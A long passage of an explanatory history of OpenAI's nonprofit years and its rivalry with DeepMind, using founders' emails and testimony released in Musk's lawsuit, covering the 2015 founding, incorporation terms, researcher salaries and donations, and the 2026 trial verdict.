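# OpenAI's nonprofit years, 2015–2019, and its aim of outpacing DeepMind

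## OpenAI, DeepMind and the documents released in the lawsuit

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and seven others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and it ran mostly on donations until March 2019, when it created a company that could take investors' money. The founders acted largely out of fear that DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, was likely to build artificial general intelligence first. They wanted somebody other than Google to do so.

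OpenAI's nonprofit years have since drawn much attention, partly because of what it became. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) put its value at $852 billion. Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026) reports the company's June 2026 disclosure that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing but had not decided on timing. Two claims about its early history are common. One is that OpenAI was racing before it had a profit motive, meaning that it set its pace, spending or risks according to what a rival was doing while no investor stood to gain. The other is that the price of computing power forced the change of 2019. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made public enough of the founders' correspondence to test both claims, though the record has gaps.

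### AGI, compute and the rules for a charity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work. Field calls the term "often vaguely defined" in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, The Verge's running guide to the trial exhibits. The founders rarely defined it when they wrote to each other. OpenAI gave its own definition in April 2018 in its Charter, a statement of principles.

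Compute is the computing power used to train AI systems, and the chips and data centers that supply it. The main chip in these years was the GPU, which suits neural networks because it does many calculations in parallel. Neural networks are the kind of software behind nearly all the AI discussed here.

OpenAI began as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which exempts such organizations from income tax. Such a charity may charge for its work, earn more than it spends and pay its staff competitive salaries, but it has no shareholders and must put any surplus back into its charitable purpose. In a November 2015 email quoted by Field, Musk told Altman that the laboratory should eventually try to earn more than its costs, but that "positive net revenue would just flow to cash reserves." The articles of incorporation, filed on 8 December 2015, likewise state that the corporation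 "is not organized for the private gain of any person."

A charity cannot sell shares to raise money, and it cannot pay researchers in its own stock, as Google could. It can own a company that does both, and OpenAI took this route in 2019. Charitable status also does not stop staff from wanting to be well paid. In his first proposal to Musk, an email of 25 May 2015 included in the online compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman already had in mind a nonprofit whose researchers would "get startup-like compensation if it works". It therefore matters whether the profit motive in question is the organization's, its investors' or its staff's.

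Several entities share the name OpenAI. "OpenAI Nonprofit" here means the charity founded in 2015, whose legal name was OpenAI, Inc. "OpenAI LP" means the company announced in 2019. The charity controlled this company, which capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment.

### The laboratories and the people

Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and he continued to run it after its sale to Google. Google had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain, which it merged with DeepMind in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI's founders did not always distinguish between the two labs. The person they worried about was Hassabis, but their concerns about hardware were more often about Google Brain, which Sutskever believed had far more GPUs than anyone else and rented some of them to DeepMind. Musk's complaint in January 2018 that OpenAI was heading for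 "certain failure relative to Google" referred to the whole company.

Musk was running the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla when Altman approached him. He became OpenAI's co-chair and its best-known donor. Altman, the other co-chair, was president of Y Combinator (YC), a Silicon Valley firm that funds and coaches startups in return for a stake in them. He became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same job at OpenAI and did much of the early hiring. Sutskever came from Google Brain to direct the research. On 11 December 2015, the day of the public launch, Musk was still asking whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and Altman replied that he "just gave his word."

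Two other people appear often in the emails, and their positions affect how to read what they wrote. Andrej Karpathy was a founding researcher at OpenAI until June 2017, when Musk hired him to lead Tesla's computer vision work. "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me," Musk wrote about the hire. Karpathy was therefore Musk's employee in January 2018, when he agreed that OpenAI could not keep up with Google. Shivon Zilis, whom Field describes as Musk's chief of staff, carried messages between Musk and the others during the 2017 negotiations. She later joined OpenAI's board, and she and Musk have children together.

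| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2015 | Altman suggests to Musk a "Manhattan Project for AI" |
| 8 December 2015 | The founders file the papers that create OpenAI Nonprofit |
| 11 December 2015 | They announce it to the public |
| September 2016 | Musk approves terms for cheap cloud computing from Microsoft |
| July 2017 | Musk, Brockman and Sutskever discuss turning to a for-profit structure |
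| September 2017 | The talks break down over who would control the new company |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves the board |
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces OpenAI LP |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion |

### How the papers came out

Almost none of this correspondence was public before 2024. On 29 February 2024, Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that they had abandoned the founding agreement. OpenAI replied in March with a post on its website that included several of Musk's own emails. Musk took the case to federal court in August, and in November his lawyers filed more emails there and asked the judge to stop OpenAI from converting into a for-profit business. OpenAI published a second post, with more emails and text messages, in December. *OpenAI Email Archives* combines the court filings and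 the two posts in chronological order, so readers can compare the two sides' selections.

Musk's request to stop the conversion failed, as Law360 reported in *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, and the case headed for trial. In January 2026 the judge refused to decide the main claims without a trial. Law360 reported this on 16 January, along with her decision to trim the claims against Microsoft, which Musk had also sued.

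Around then, pretrial discovery brought out more private papers, including passages from Brockman's journal. Authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright in New York soon demanded the journal too. On 4 February OpenAI urged the judge there to refuse, calling the demand a "severe invasion of privacy" even though excerpts had already come out in Musk's case.

The trial began in Oakland with jury selection on 27 April 2026, and the court started releasing exhibits two days later. Field lists nine for the first day, including Altman's June 2015 plan for the laboratory, the articles of incorporation, and a photograph of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, delivering a supercomputer. The court released most of the angry emails of September 2017 on the second day and further exhibits in May.

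### The claims and the verdict

Musk's central claim was breach of charitable trust. Under that doctrine, whoever accepts money given for a stated charitable purpose must use it for that purpose. Musk had given about $38 million, according to both AP and Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and he argued that Altman and Brockman had taken it for a nonprofit and then built a business with it. He also claimed that the two had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped. Earlier versions of the suit also alleged fraud. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to OpenAI's charitable arm, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the for-profit company dismantled.

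Musk's lawyers told the court that the nonprofit had become a "shell" after 2019 because staff and intellectual property had moved to the new company. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had supported a for-profit subsidiary, had left when the others would not give him control of it, and now owned a competitor, xAI. One of OpenAI's lawyers, Sarah Eddy, argued that his donations had come without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that the court therefore had to consider whether the founders' messages to one another had created such a trust. The answer depends largely on the emails of 2015 to 2017.

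On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years, and they concluded that he had known of the conduct he complained about for longer than that when he filed in 2024. The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding as the court's own and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. Neither judge nor jury ruled on whether OpenAI's founders had promised Musk a permanent nonprofit, or broken such a promise, so the verdict doesn't support either side's version of the history.

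Musk announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when he learned of the conduct is a question of fact and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's view. It is unclear from press coverage whether he filed the appeal, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

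OpenAI changed its form again on 28 October 2025, when the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. This is a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as returns. OpenAI Nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its directors and can remove them. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the deal closed the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

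### Limits of the record

Both sides picked documents that helped their case, so a reader who saw only one selection could easily be misled. In November 2015, for example, Musk told Altman in one email to make the laboratory an "independent, pure play 501c3", which sounds as if he was insisting on a charity. In another, on 20 November, he objected to the plan for a nonprofit whose staff would receive YC stock and thought it "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary company with shareholders. *OpenAI Email Archives* includes the second email but not the first, which Field lists among the trial exhibits released on 29 April 2026. Together, the emails show that Musk had not settled on a structure a few weeks before the launch, which neither side had much reason to stress.

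Redactions are a smaller problem, though some fall in awkward places. On 21 July 2017 Brockman sent Musk a three-step path for OpenAI: a research nonprofit until the end of that year, then a for-profit company that would also make hardware, then a "Government project", with a question mark for the date. In the compilation, a long redacted passage follows, where he might have given his reasons. The copies also differ. Field's summary of the trial exhibit for this exchange mentions Musk offering Tesla cars to the team, but the compiled text does not. The timestamps are unreliable too. Musk's reply to Brockman that day is stamped with the same minute as the message it answers, so it is safer to rely on the date than the time.

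The worst gaps come from telephone calls and meetings. Musk's entire answer to Altman's proposal of 25 May 2015 was "Probably worth a conversation". The next email in the compilation, dated 24 June, contains a worked-out plan for staffing, governance and pay, to which Musk replied "Agree on all". Anything the two men said to each other in the month between is missing.

The same thing happened in July 2017, when more was at stake. Sutskever wrote on the 12th that he had an idea for securing exclusive access to new chips and that it was "best to discuss on a call." The next evening Brockman texted Zilis about a conversation with Musk. According to Brockman, Musk had said that a nonprofit was right early on but "may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Because Brockman sent the text so soon afterwards, it is good evidence of what he took away from the conversation, but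 weaker evidence of what Musk said. Musk's own emails from that month are short. On the 21st he wrote, "Let's talk Sat or Sun," adding only that he had "a tentative game plan".

Zilis's notes of 28 August 2017 are the fullest statement of what Brockman and Sutskever wanted at that point, but they are also secondhand. She called them a "distillation of that random walk of a conversation" and told Musk she was not arguing for anything in them.

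Altman also had every reason to stress what would persuade Musk in his early emails to him, because he wanted Musk's money and name. The emails are firm evidence of what Altman told Musk, but less firm evidence of what Altman privately believed. Brockman's journal does not have that problem, but it gives only one founder's view.

Testimony from 2026 needs even more caution. The witnesses were under oath, but they were recalling events from seven to eleven years earlier, and some had a lot to gain or lose. Brockman told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, AP reported. Documents from the time sometimes support the testimony. Altman testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", and his June 2015 plan did leave decisions about the technology to a group of five. Testimony without such support rests only on an interested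 party's memory.

The documents contain little from DeepMind itself. Nearly everything in them about its plans, hardware and intentions comes from its competitors, and some of it was rumor at the time. On the morning of the launch, Altman warned Musk in an email with the subject line "just got word..." that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI in order to kill the project. He did not say who had told him.

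## 2015: why the founders wanted a rival to DeepMind

Musk's worries about AI go back at least to 2012, when he met Hassabis at a conference. He later showed Hassabis around SpaceX, and over lunch there he said he wanted people on Mars in case war or an asteroid ended civilization on Earth. Hassabis told him to add superintelligent machines to his list of dangers. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, recounts that Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it.

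He also discussed the subject with Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive, a friend of more than a decade. They fell out over it at one of Musk's birthday parties in the Napa Valley. Musk argued that machines might replace people, and Page called him a "speciesist", someone biased in favor of his own species. Isaacson dates the party to 2013. ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, dates it to July 2015. The reporters' sources included two of the guests, so the account of the quarrel doesn't depend on Musk alone, and their date is probably more reliable. If the party was in July 2015, the quarrel came after Altman had proposed the laboratory and Musk had accepted his plan.

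Musk nevertheless testified on 28 April 2026 that OpenAI exists because of the insult, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he also said that Page thought it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity so long as the AI survived, and that Page never spoke to him again after he recruited Sutskever. Musk is the only source for the claim that the insult led to OpenAI and for Page's comment on extinction. However, ABS News Service reports that the two men had stopped speaking soon after the party, months before Sutskever joined OpenAI.

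There is better evidence that losing DeepMind motivated Musk. When he heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy the laboratory, he and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise enough money to prevent it. They talked to Hassabis on Skype for an hour from an upstairs closet at a Los Angeles party. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him, according to Isaacson. Google announced the purchase in January 2014 anyway. Sebastian Mallaby is harsher about Musk's motives in *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis. He writes that Musk stayed bitter about the failed bid and wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't, in a passage reproduced in *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the biography.

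Hassabis had his own reasons for choosing Google. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes a talk he gave beside San Francisco Bay in August 2010, in which he named AGI as his goal. He had also told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Then researchers became very expensive. In late 2012, Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and the Chinese company Baidu bid for the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, including Sutskever, and Google got them for $44 million.

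According to ABS News Service, Hassabis concluded that he had to sell DeepMind, and he and his co-founders set two conditions. Nobody could use its technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any AGI. Google bought the company for $650 million. Facebook offered the founders more but refused the conditions. *Book review* says Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute, while Musk's ability to raise the money looked doubtful.

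### Altman's case for a second laboratory

In May 2015 Musk met President Obama and suggested that the government regulate AI. He told Isaacson that Obama had understood the danger but was not going to do anything about it. On the 25th of that month Altman sent Musk the email that started OpenAI. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it from the court record. It is only a few lines long, and the argument runs like this:

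1. Stopping humanity from developing AI is "almost definitely not" possible.
2. If AI is coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first."
3. YC might therefore start a project of its own, hire many of the top 50 or so researchers, and give the world ownership of the technology through a nonprofit.

The auction for Hinton is good evidence that the research would have continued whatever any single company did, but that isn't enough to support Altman's argument. Even if nobody could stop AI, governments and laboratories might have been able to slow it, in which case pressing them to do so was an alternative to building a rival. Altman promised to support regulation, but on 24 June he told Musk that they should wait to release a public letter about it until the laboratory was under way. The case that regulation was hopeless rests on one meeting with Obama, and Musk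 is the only source for what happened there.

Mallaby is inclined to think a race was inevitable. *Book review* questions this, noting that countries have signed nuclear treaties despite being more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now. The treaties show that rivals can agree to hold back, but not that anyone could have arranged such an agreement on AI in 2015.

Altman did not explain in the email why he preferred somebody other than Google, but some reasons appear elsewhere. His June plan described a "distributed version of the future that seems the safest", and Isaacson reports that the founders discussed at a dinner whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many competing systems would keep one another in check. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk later told the jury that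 Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time. That was an exaggeration, since Baidu was still bidding against Google when Hinton stopped the auction, but Google did own both DeepMind and Google Brain.

An argument for having many laboratories is different from an argument for one particular laboratory developing advanced AI first. A "Manhattan Project" whose governors decide what to do with the result would also concentrate power. Preferring it to Google means believing that its governors would be more careful than Google's.

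The best evidence about Google came a few weeks later, when the independent board that DeepMind had asked for held its first meeting at SpaceX on 14 August 2015. Musk was there, along with Page, Google's other co-founder Sergey Brin, its chairman Eric Schmidt, the investor Reid Hoffman and the philosopher Toby Ord. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", warning of disinformation and of the public turning on Google as jobs disappeared. ABS News Service reports that Schmidt thought the worries overblown, that Page agreed with him, and that the board never met again. There were therefore good grounds for doubting that Google would accept outside control of AGI, though there was much less evidence about how Altman and Musk would behave in the same position.

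Altman's email also leaves out how Google might respond. A second project could slow Google's by hiring away its researchers. If only about 50 researchers really mattered, as Altman seemed to think, losing any of them would set Google back, and losing Sutskever would set it back a lot. But a new competitor also gives the old one a reason to hurry, brings new money into the field, and may publish results that the old one can use. Karpathy raised this last possibility in a January 2018 email that Field quotes. He wrote that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing, it might be "making things worse", because Google could easily copy its advances and apply them at scale.

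DeepMind was already moving quickly without any push from OpenAI. Its AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players only a few months after OpenAI's launch, too soon for the new laboratory to have had much to do with it. The clearest sign of acceleration came much later, when Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", five months after consumers took up ChatGPT. OpenAI was a very different organization by then, and nobody can know how those years would have gone without it. Still, there is direct testimony that OpenAI eventually made Google hurry, and little sign beyond a few departures that it ever slowed Google down, so having a second laboratory probably sped up both.

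Altman reasoned that the benefit would come from someone other than Google developing AI first. A laboratory that came second would add to the competition without delivering that benefit, so the plan made sense only if the new group could move faster than Google.

### From five governors to a charity

Altman's plan of 24 June began with seven to ten people in a spare YC building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five governors would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. They would be Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The person running the team probably wouldn't be a governor. Researchers would get a salary and YC stock, so they could get rich in a way that didn't depend on what they built. Altman hoped this would remove some of the conflict of interest.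 The list of donors that OpenAI published in December doesn't include Gates, Omidyar or Moskovitz.

Later that summer Musk and Altman had dinner at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park with several researchers, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. ABS News Service describes this dinner as the beginning of OpenAI, but Musk had already agreed to a fairly detailed plan.

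In October Altman wrote to Musk about money and control. He suggested that the two of them start a safety board, add up to three more members over the next year, and treat it as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, as in missile launches, where two people have to turn their keys together. Musk answered that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to fund something that turned out to be heading in the wrong direction. The same email mentions a $100 million commitment and $30 million over five years. Field reads the larger sum as Musk's own commitment, with the $30 million on top. But OpenAI's March 2024 post gives $100 million as the total that Altman and Brockman first planned to raise, which fits the November emails better.

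Musk proposed the name "Freemind" in November to suggest digital intelligence that everyone could use freely, "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach." Altman suggested "Axon" or something related to the mathematician Alan Turing. Musk liked the Turing idea but wanted to avoid any association with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, because it sounded too much like replacing humans. He also offered the laboratory Tesla's sensor data and as much of his own time as would be useful, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla. If AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, he wrote in an email, "then action should follow belief". That email is much better evidence of his motives in 2015 than his testimony about Page.

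By 20 November the five governors had become a board of three: Altman, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. Altman intended the bylaws to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and he intended to mention the rule in employment contracts. That day Musk suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it, objecting that a nonprofit salary combined with YC stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". Researchers would be working for a charity while their fortunes depended on a portfolio of unrelated startups. In a company, they could own part of what they were building, which Altman's June plan had tried to prevent.

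Musk seems to have dropped the idea within days. Field dates his email calling for a "pure play" charity only to November, but it was probably written around the 22nd. The email mentions a "great call" with Brockman at the start and proposes cash bonuses that staff could convert into YC or SpaceX stock. On 22 November, Brockman thanked Musk for a call, and Musk suggested the same kind of bonus to him. When OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk in April 2026 about his early interest in a for-profit company, Musk complained that the questions were "designed to trick me", according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026).

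The published emails don't show when the founders settled on a charity. In a December 2024 post, OpenAI (2024) says only that "We felt a nonprofit was the right path at the time". Musk explained the choice in court by saying that an open-source nonprofit would be the opposite of Google. The founders also had a practical reason, according to the emails. They couldn't match Google's pay, and a public-spirited structure gave them something else to offer researchers.

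### The $1 billion pledge and the launch text

Brockman sent Musk a draft announcement on 22 November. Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as "a neutral group" and shift the conversation toward humanity winning "rather than any particular group or company." Musk approved of the draft but asked for a version with more appeal to the general public, because he wanted people to root for OpenAI.

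Musk also wanted to announce a funding commitment of $1 billion, because he thought a figure like $100 million would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". "This is real," he wrote, and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not provide. He offered no budget to justify the $1 billion, and the donors went on to pay only a fraction of it.

On 8 December Musk and Altman traded drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs. Musk wrote that morning that the point of the announcement was "to attract top talent", and he wasn't sure that Brockman understood this. Both men admitted in their drafts that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". In the text that OpenAI (2015) published three days later, "the work is difficult" replaced that admission.

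The announcement described a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" that would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Within weeks there was a dispute over how far that openness should go. The donors were Altman, Brockman, Musk, Hoffman, the YC co-founder Jessica Livingston, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys and YC Research, YC's nonprofit research arm. Together they had committed $1 billion, although OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction of this in the next few years". The announcement does not mention Google or DeepMind. The closest it comes to the argument of 25 May is a line saying it is important to have a leading institution that can put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest" when human-level AI is within reach.

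### The purpose clause in the incorporation papers

Delaware received OpenAI's certificate of incorporation at 2:22 p.m. on 8 December 2015, a few hours after Musk and Altman had exchanged drafts. OpenAI included a copy in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it sent to the California attorney general. Under the certificate, the corporation's specific purpose is "to provide funding for research, development and distribution" of technology related to AI, and it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable."

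Field's guide to the trial exhibits gives different wording under the same date. In that version, the corporation's purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and it will seek to "distribute" its technology, with no mention of open source. Field was most likely quoting a later restatement of the certificate. The change probably came after 28 August 2017, because California received the older wording on that date.

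The difference matters for any argument about what OpenAI promised at the start. The original never mentions AGI. It mentions open source but qualifies it with "when applicable," which leaves OpenAI wide latitude. It also irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to its charitable purposes and requires any assets left at dissolution to go to another tax-exempt nonprofit or to a government.

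Altman's "second key" is harder to find, because the certificate contains no rule about dangerous technology. Altman had meant to put the rule in the bylaws, but the bylaws in the California filing have no heading for it among their articles on members, directors, committees and grants. The form lists only Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark as directors, not Sutskever. If the rule was written down, it was somewhere less prominent than the bylaws.

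### DeepMind's counteroffers and Hassabis's anger

At 11:30 on the morning of the launch, 11 December, Altman warned Musk that he expected DeepMind to make counteroffers the next day. DeepMind seemed ready to "go to war", he wrote, and had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", the field's main annual conference. He asked whether Musk objected to raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the team cared mainly about the mission, but a raise would be a good sign that OpenAI would look after them. Musk offered to call anyone who was wavering. At 12:35 Altman reported that everyone felt great and was more or less daring DeepMind to try. The launch announcement was due at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time.

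OpenAI raised salaries the day after the launch. In an email to Musk on 21 February 2016, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman recalled that the founding team's offers had been $175,000 each and that OpenAI had added $100,000 to everyone's salary, a 57% increase. In return, it asked each of them for "a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers". The announcement named nine researchers and engineers, so the raise cost roughly $900,000 a year if all nine got it.

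OpenAI raised its pay because of a rumor that DeepMind would make massive counteroffers, but it is unclear whether those ever came. Brockman's email gives one figure from DeepMind, an offer of $250,000 a year to "John", presumably the founding researcher John Schulman, who thought he could easily negotiate it up to $300,000. Brockman did not say when DeepMind made the offer. An offer of $250,000 would have beaten OpenAI's original salary but not the new one.

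Hassabis saw the launch as a betrayal. He had hoped that the best AI researchers would work as a single team, and Mallaby describes him imagining a group of elite scientists building safe superintelligence in a secluded research center. People who share this hope call it the "singleton" scenario. It appeals to them because a team with no rivals can take as long as it needs. Altman's "Manhattan Project" was a similar plan with different people in charge, which is partly why the two could not both succeed.

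According to the passages from Mallaby in *Book review*, Hassabis was also angry because he felt that Musk and Hoffman had come to the August board meeting as trusted guests, listened to DeepMind's plans, and used what they heard to "double-cross him." The dates support part of this, since Musk had accepted Altman's plan for a rival laboratory seven weeks before he met with DeepMind's founders at SpaceX. But the plan already had its main features by then, and the published emails don't show him or Hoffman using anything they learned at the meeting. Musk told people that Hassabis was an evil genius, citing Hassabis's past work on a video game called *Evil Genius*.

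DeepMind's founders came to share some of Musk's distrust of Google. In 2017, they tried to break away from the company because they were increasingly worried about what it would do with their inventions. ABS News Service reports that Google raised pay and stock awards for the founders and their staff, and that the founders stayed.

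## 2016: competing for researchers on donated money

OpenAI had no investors, product or customers in 2016, so it competed with DeepMind for researchers rather than business. Much of what OpenAI's leaders wrote to one another that year was about hiring researchers, paying them and convincing them that the new laboratory was serious.

### Musk's odds on DeepMind

On 19 February 2016, Musk wrote to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" was increasing every year. He said the chance might not pass 50% within two or three years but would probably pass 10%, which didn't sound crazy to him given DeepMind's resources. He didn't define "a deep mind", though he presumably meant something like AGI, and he offered no calculation. He also told them that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, a rule that tends to produce high estimates.

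Musk wanted OpenAI to redouble its search for the best people and work with "a high sense of urgency", though he agreed that hiring weak candidates in a hurry would do no good. He also wanted a significant result within six to nine months to attract recruits. It didn't have to be a "whopper breakthrough", as long as it made "key talent around the world" take notice.

Musk suggested that linking many neural networks together might be a key part of getting machines to grasp concepts. Sutskever replied at 10:28 that morning, in an email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, that concepts were only one of several unsolved problems. Machines also had to learn from unlabeled data, apply what they learned to new tasks, and keep learning over time. They were "doing pretty badly with language" too.

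He thought AI was out of reach because "we lack key ideas", and that such ideas came from top people. He said computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. He considered massive computer clusters well worth getting, though they "play a less important role". He was confident of a "conventionally significant result" on Musk's schedule, but warned that a field-changing one would take longer.

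In early 2016, Sutskever thought ideas, not compute, were the bottleneck in AI research, a view that suited a charity. If he was right, OpenAI could hope to keep up with Google by employing a few dozen exceptional people, which donors could afford, without having to match Google's data centers, which were beyond their means. By the summer of 2017, he had changed his mind about compute.

Musk was less confident. In another 2016 email to Brockman and Sutskever, he called a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding "extremely alarming". He felt that DeepMind was "playing the Super Bowl" while OpenAI was playing the Puppy Bowl, a television show in which puppies play in a model stadium. *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, digitpatrox's copy of a Verge article, quotes that email and Brockman's May 2026 testimony. Brockman told the court that Musk was "very consistent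 and fixated" on Hassabis, and recalled him asking at a dinner, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" As a defendant, Brockman had a reason to make Musk look obsessive, but Musk's emails from the time support him on the fixation.

### Salaries and rival offers

On 21 February Brockman asked Musk for guidance on OpenAI's first full-time offers since the launch. OpenAI had raised the founding team's pay to head off DeepMind's expected counteroffers, and each member was earning $275,000 plus YC stock. New recruits would get a salary of $175,000 and an annual bonus of $125,000, which they could take as YC or SpaceX stock. Depending on performance, the bonus might be nothing or much more than $125,000.

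Brockman had a way to make the bonus look larger. He assumed that YC stock would take eight years to turn into cash, and he discounted its value by 20% for each year. By that method, $125,000 of stock would eventually be worth $125,000 ÷ 0.8⁸, or about $745,000, which he rounded to $750,000. He thought this number "sounds a lot more impressive", though he admitted that the stock was hard to value. It would reach that value only if YC's startups gained 25% a year for eight years.

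He also listed what other employers were paying or offering:

| Researcher | Employer | Pay or offer per year | Brockman's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John", presumably John Schulman | DeepMind | $250,000 in total | Thought he could easily get $300,000 |
| "Wojciech", presumably Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook | About $1.25 million | A verbal offer, with no letter |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | $800,000 | Much of it in stock that he had yet to earn |
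| Ian Goodfellow | Google | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock | "Google will fight for him" |
| Unnamed candidates | Apple | $550,000 in cash, presumably plus stock | Nobody good seemed to be accepting |

Tulloch was close to accepting OpenAI's offer but worried about the pay cut, which would have been more than 60% even with a full bonus. Brockman planned to give Goodfellow the same terms as the founding team, which would have raised his salary by $110,000 but replaced $600,000 a year in Google stock with YC stock.

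Musk treated pay as a contest with DeepMind, even though its offer was the lowest on the list and the largest came from Facebook and Google. "Let's go higher," he replied just after midnight on the 22nd, because without the best people in the world OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind." He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Brockman answered twelve minutes later that he had read him "loud and clear". Musk had removed the limit on pay to compete with DeepMind, although OpenAI had no earnings. The published emails don't show how far the offers then rose.

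Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis at DeepMind in those years, called most of the emails' claims about the laboratory "absolute rubbish" after they came out in November 2024, and described its staff as "simply scientists, figuring out intelligence". The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) quotes him and notes that he had since become a vice president at Microsoft AI. Musk's phrase had some basis in Hassabis's hope for a single elite team to build AGI, but Musk offered no evidence in the email that Hassabis wanted to rule the world with it.

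### Who paid for it

That February, Altman also emailed Musk that he expected to need more money than he had budgeted because of "the salaries in the field" and "the speed at which you want to grow". Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, with $10 million a year from Altman and $5 million a year from other donors. The total would be $105 million, roughly a tenth of the commitment OpenAI had announced in December. The yearly figures come from techyes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*, a copy of a later version of The Verge's exhibit list.

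Musk didn't quite keep to this schedule. Jared Birchall, who managed his money, later put Musk's 2016 gifts at $15.4 million. OpenAI's tax return for the year lists 52 employees and about $13 million in revenue, nearly all from donations. The revenue was probably lower than Musk's gifts because some of his money went first to another nonprofit, YC Org, while OpenAI was preparing to receive it. OpenAI (2024) says the nonprofit raised a total of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

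At the new-hire salary of $175,000, a staff of 52 would cost about $9 million a year before bonuses. Paying researchers competitively could therefore use up most of a year's donations, leaving little for computers.

Musk also helped in other ways. In April he asked Jensen Huang of Nvidia to sell OpenAI an early unit of a new supercomputer, stressing that the laboratory was a nonprofit with no connection to Tesla. Huang promised OpenAI one of the first. Musk also took responsibility for the lease on OpenAI's San Francisco offices and told Birchall, "I don't want Sam on the lease." But in July, five months after his call for urgency, he told Birchall that he had "very little bandwidth to think about the company" and worried that Altman's firm, YC, was running it as an extension of itself.

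### The dispute over openness

OpenAI could also offer researchers the freedom to publish, which its leaders emphasized in public. "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone," Altman told the journalist Steven Levy in December 2015. Levy asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil". Musk said the founders had debated the question quite a bit. Altman gave the founders' argument that many AIs would keep one another in check.

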